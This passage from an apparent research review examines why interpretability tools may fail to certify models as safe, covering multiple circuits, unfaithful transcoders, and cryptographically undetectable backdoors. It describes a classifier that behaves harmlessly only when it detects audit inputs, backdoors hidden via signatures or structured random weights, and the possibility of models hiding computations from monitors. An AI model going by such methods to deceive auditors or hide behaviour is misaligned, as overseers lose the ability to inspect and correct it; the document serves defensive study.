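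Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state which behaviours, features or computations the team examined, and with which tools. For example, a team should write that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists. This advice is good but can be hard to follow. Their 30% figure is hypothetical, and they assume that someone can measure it. Nobody has an agreed unit for the computation in a language model, and counting neurons could give a very different percentage from counting features.

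They also recommend combining internal analysis with behavioural tests. If each approach missed 20% of weaknesses and the misses were independent, the two together would miss only 4%. But the misses may not be independent. For example, a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase is hard to find by testing outputs, and it may also leave no trace in the activations that investigators record on ordinary prompts.

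### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even full coverage might not produce a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

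Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation either. The researchers wrote down two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for each. They tested each match by changing internal values and checking that the output changed as it would if the network were running that algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose with network size, from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

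These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

If two explanations make the same predictions and support the same interventions, it may not matter which is true. This argument is convincing for XOR, which has only four possible inputs. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks for each of the two acceptable combinations, and anyone can confirm that they always agree. But researchers can test a language model's circuits on only a small sample of inputs, so two circuits that agree on the sample may disagree on the prompt an attacker chooses.

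The choice also matters for repairs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of a network with six components. Writing ⊕ for XOR, the components compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, and 0

and the network combines them with XOR. Everything cancels except x₂, which is the output. The first component gives this output by itself, and if a defender removes it, the output is stuck at 0. It is therefore both sufficient and necessary, and the defender might think that removing it had eliminated the behaviour. But if later changes disabled the third and fifth components too, the second and fourth would produce x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and the behaviour would return. The memorised pictures that survived the removal of individual neurons are a real case of a behaviour with more than one route.

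### One task, explained three times

Researchers can take years to discover what an explanation leaves out, even when they agree on the network and the task. Between 2023 and 2024, three teams explained how a network with one hidden layer learns to combine the elements of a group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

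Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network uses matrices to combine rearrangements. Each rearrangement can be represented as a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The weights of each neuron were built from the entries of such matrices, which suggested that the network multiplied them. The explanation did not specify how the neurons carried out the multiplication.

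*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) proposed that the network finds the right answer by elimination. Neurons responded alike to all the rearrangements in certain sets, called cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place. Each neuron was nearly inactive when the right answer belonged to its set, and otherwise raised the scores of answers outside the set. This left open how the network came to have weights that gave the right answer the highest overall score.

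*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, typically five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for every pair of these vectors, and the neurons give the right answer only as a complete set. This also explained an older puzzle, which was why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The common type needs 5² = 25 neurons, and the rare one needs 10² = 100.

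Wu and colleagues tested the three explanations by trying to turn each into a proof about the network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the largest possible difference between its scores and those of the real network. For example, if the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above every other answer, and the difference between the networks can change this lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also be right. The program counts the questions for which such an argument works.

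The researchers applied this to 100 trained networks. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for all of them, and the matrix explanation gave no useful guarantee. The researchers' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every question. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and many of these turned out to work differently from how the explanation describes.

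The patterns the earlier teams reported were real and appeared in all the networks. Their explanations had also passed the usual kind of check. Stander and colleagues had changed the networks' internal values and got results that fitted their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true and got results in the same direction. Interventions can therefore refute an explanation more convincingly than they can confirm it, which weakens many of the causal claims made about larger models.

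A proof of this kind comes closest to using an explanation to show that a model makes no errors, because it covers every input. However, the task was so small that a computer could check every question in 2.2 seconds without any explanation. A language model has far too many inputs to check this way, and nobody has explained one precisely enough for such a proof. Specifying what to prove is also hard, because "never helps an attacker" is much vaguer than "gives the right answer".

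### Stand-in models that take another route

Wu and colleagues could study their networks directly, but researchers often study a large language model through a stand-in, such as a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder. A stand-in can match the original model's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose the original computes x and the stand-in computes x², and researchers compare them only at x = 0 and x = 1. The outputs match at both points, but at x = 2 the original gives 2 and the stand-in gives 4.

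*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects to attribution graphs because researchers who judge a transcoder by its outputs cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same output in tests. Interventions in the original model, like those Anthropic used to check its graphs, are a good answer to this objection when researchers have found a mechanism. They don't help show that the model has no weaknesses, because researchers cannot intervene on a feature that the transcoder never represented.

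*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced circuits in models of four sizes and found none of one type in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The paper argued that the stand-in could not explain their absence, because it chose the same next token as the original model 98.7% of the time. This agreement shows that the stand-in predicts well, but the stand-in could still reach the same tokens in another way, so the original may have circuits that the tracing missed.

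Comparing rates of change is a stricter test. At x = 1, the output of x² rises twice as fast as that of x, so the test would distinguish the two functions even though their outputs are equal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal to penalise a transcoder during training whenever its derivatives differ from the model's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely the derivatives matched for six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower in late layers than the models' own neurons. Most of the transcoders' match came from features that closely resembled single neurons.

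Another test replaces only some of the original model's layers with the stand-in's. If each stand-in layer does the same job as the layer it replaces, the mixed model should still work. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a stand-in trained without one of the usual penalties still had internal states close to the original's. But mixing its layers with the original's changed the output much more than mixing in layers from a stand-in trained with that penalty. Comparing only internal states would not have revealed this difference.

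How closely a replacement model must match the original depends on its purpose. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders and compared the resulting pictures with the original's on 512 prompts. The pictures were similar but not identical, which the paper considers good enough for tracing circuits. That is reasonable for studying how the generator usually draws, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, which 512 prompts could easily miss.

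### Inputs unlike those in the test

Researchers check explanations on the inputs they have, but models later receive different ones. Barez and colleagues note that steering vectors often work less well on related tasks than on the task they were derived from. A vector that reduces insults on an English test set may do little to reduce insults in new slang or other languages. Such failures are easy to miss because the program raises no error when the vector stops having an effect.

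Hadad and colleagues try to replace sampled inputs with a guarantee. They feed the same input to the full network G and to a circuit C taken from it. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input z within a distance ε of a tested input x:

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input, while the new method produced circuits proven to match it throughout the region.

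Hadad and colleagues have so far applied this method only to the kind of image networks that verification researchers use as standard tests. The guarantee also covers only inputs close to the tested ones. These include a slightly altered photograph, but not a jailbreak that rewrites a request as a play, because its wording is far from the original. The method therefore works well against small disturbances but poorly against attackers who can write whatever they like.

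### Explanations made to mislead

A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between test inputs and real ones. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods that explain a decision by running the model on altered copies of the input. These copies often look unlike real data. The researchers built a classifier that discriminated by race on real records but followed a harmless rule when it detected an altered copy, so the explanations described the harmless rule.

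Auditors who can read a model's weights are harder to fool in this way, but adaptive attackers have also defeated detectors that read its activations. Barez and colleagues add that sufficiently capable models might learn to hide their computations from tools that developers deploy or describe online, though they present this as a possibility, not an observation. They advise developers to test each safeguard against an adversary who knows exactly how it works, and to use several different kinds of safeguards. A detector that passes such a test deserves more trust, but the test covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

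### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

Better tools could reduce all the problems described so far, but cryptography sets a firmer limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, without the bank finding out. They prove that the company can do this in two situations.

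One proof covers any classifier, provided the bank can only run it and observe the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker determines the outcome when part of an application is a valid signature for the rest. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does. A bank that could read the weights still couldn't produce a valid signature, but it might notice the checker, since the method does not hide it.

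The other proof holds even if the bank has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it covers only very simple networks. The main example classifies an input x by computing

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The program picks the vectors gᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The company instead picks vectors that look random but share a hidden pattern, which gives it a secret key it can add to any input. Adding the key reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. Telling these vectors from truly random ones in a reasonable time would require solving lattice problems, which are the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, under a different assumption.

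*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the second kind of result to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while hardly changing the output, so a system might mistake one thing for another. Extra computing power barely helps to detect the backdoor from the weights, because honest and dishonest training produce almost the same distribution of networks.

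### What the theorems mean for ordinary models

Language model developers also start from random weights, but they then train nearly all of them, and none of these proofs about readable weights covers that procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave open whether their hidden backdoors would survive further training. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that does cover some language models. It relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic method of making a program unreadable, and is far from practical. In this construction, even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

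*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) presents a result that favours defenders against the most common type of backdoor. The attacker plants this type only through the labels of poisoned training examples, meaning the responses paired with each input, so the model has to learn from these examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

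Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers to train on, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides scored about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

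This result concerns defenders who already have examples of the trigger. It does not help them discover that a backdoor exists, and getting the examples may be the hardest part. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt, and Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely examples. The method worked well for one or two strings, needed somewhat more data for three to eight, and failed in most runs with ten. An attacker can also get around the theorem by writing the backdoor directly into the weights. A 2024 method that Kaneko cites does this with cryptographic circuits in a transformer.

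| Result | Models covered | What the defender has | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | The defender cannot find an input on which the backdoor acts |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Certain networks with one hidden layer that stays random | Weights, architecture and training data | The defender cannot tell whether there is a backdoor |
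| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other restrictions | All weights | The defender can hardly do better than guessing whether there is a backdoor |
| Kaneko | Models backdoored only through the labels of poisoned data | Weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

The theorems rule out a method that would certify every possible model, including one that its supplier designed to deceive, but they do not show that backdoors in today's chatbots are undetectable. The theorems matter less to a company that trains its own model and controls the process than to one that downloads a finished model from an unknown supplier.

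### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest measures that do not depend on detection. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and require a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. This would stop the backdoors that depend on tampered randomness, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. The customer must also know which procedure to ask for, and many customers hire a supplier because they lack that expertise.

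A customer who has only the finished model may not be able to remove a backdoor by training the model a little further, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can build any network so that this kind of training leaves it unchanged. The customer could also run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This cancels the effect of any change to the input that is much smaller than the noise. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and enough noise to block those may make the model useless for ordinary inputs.
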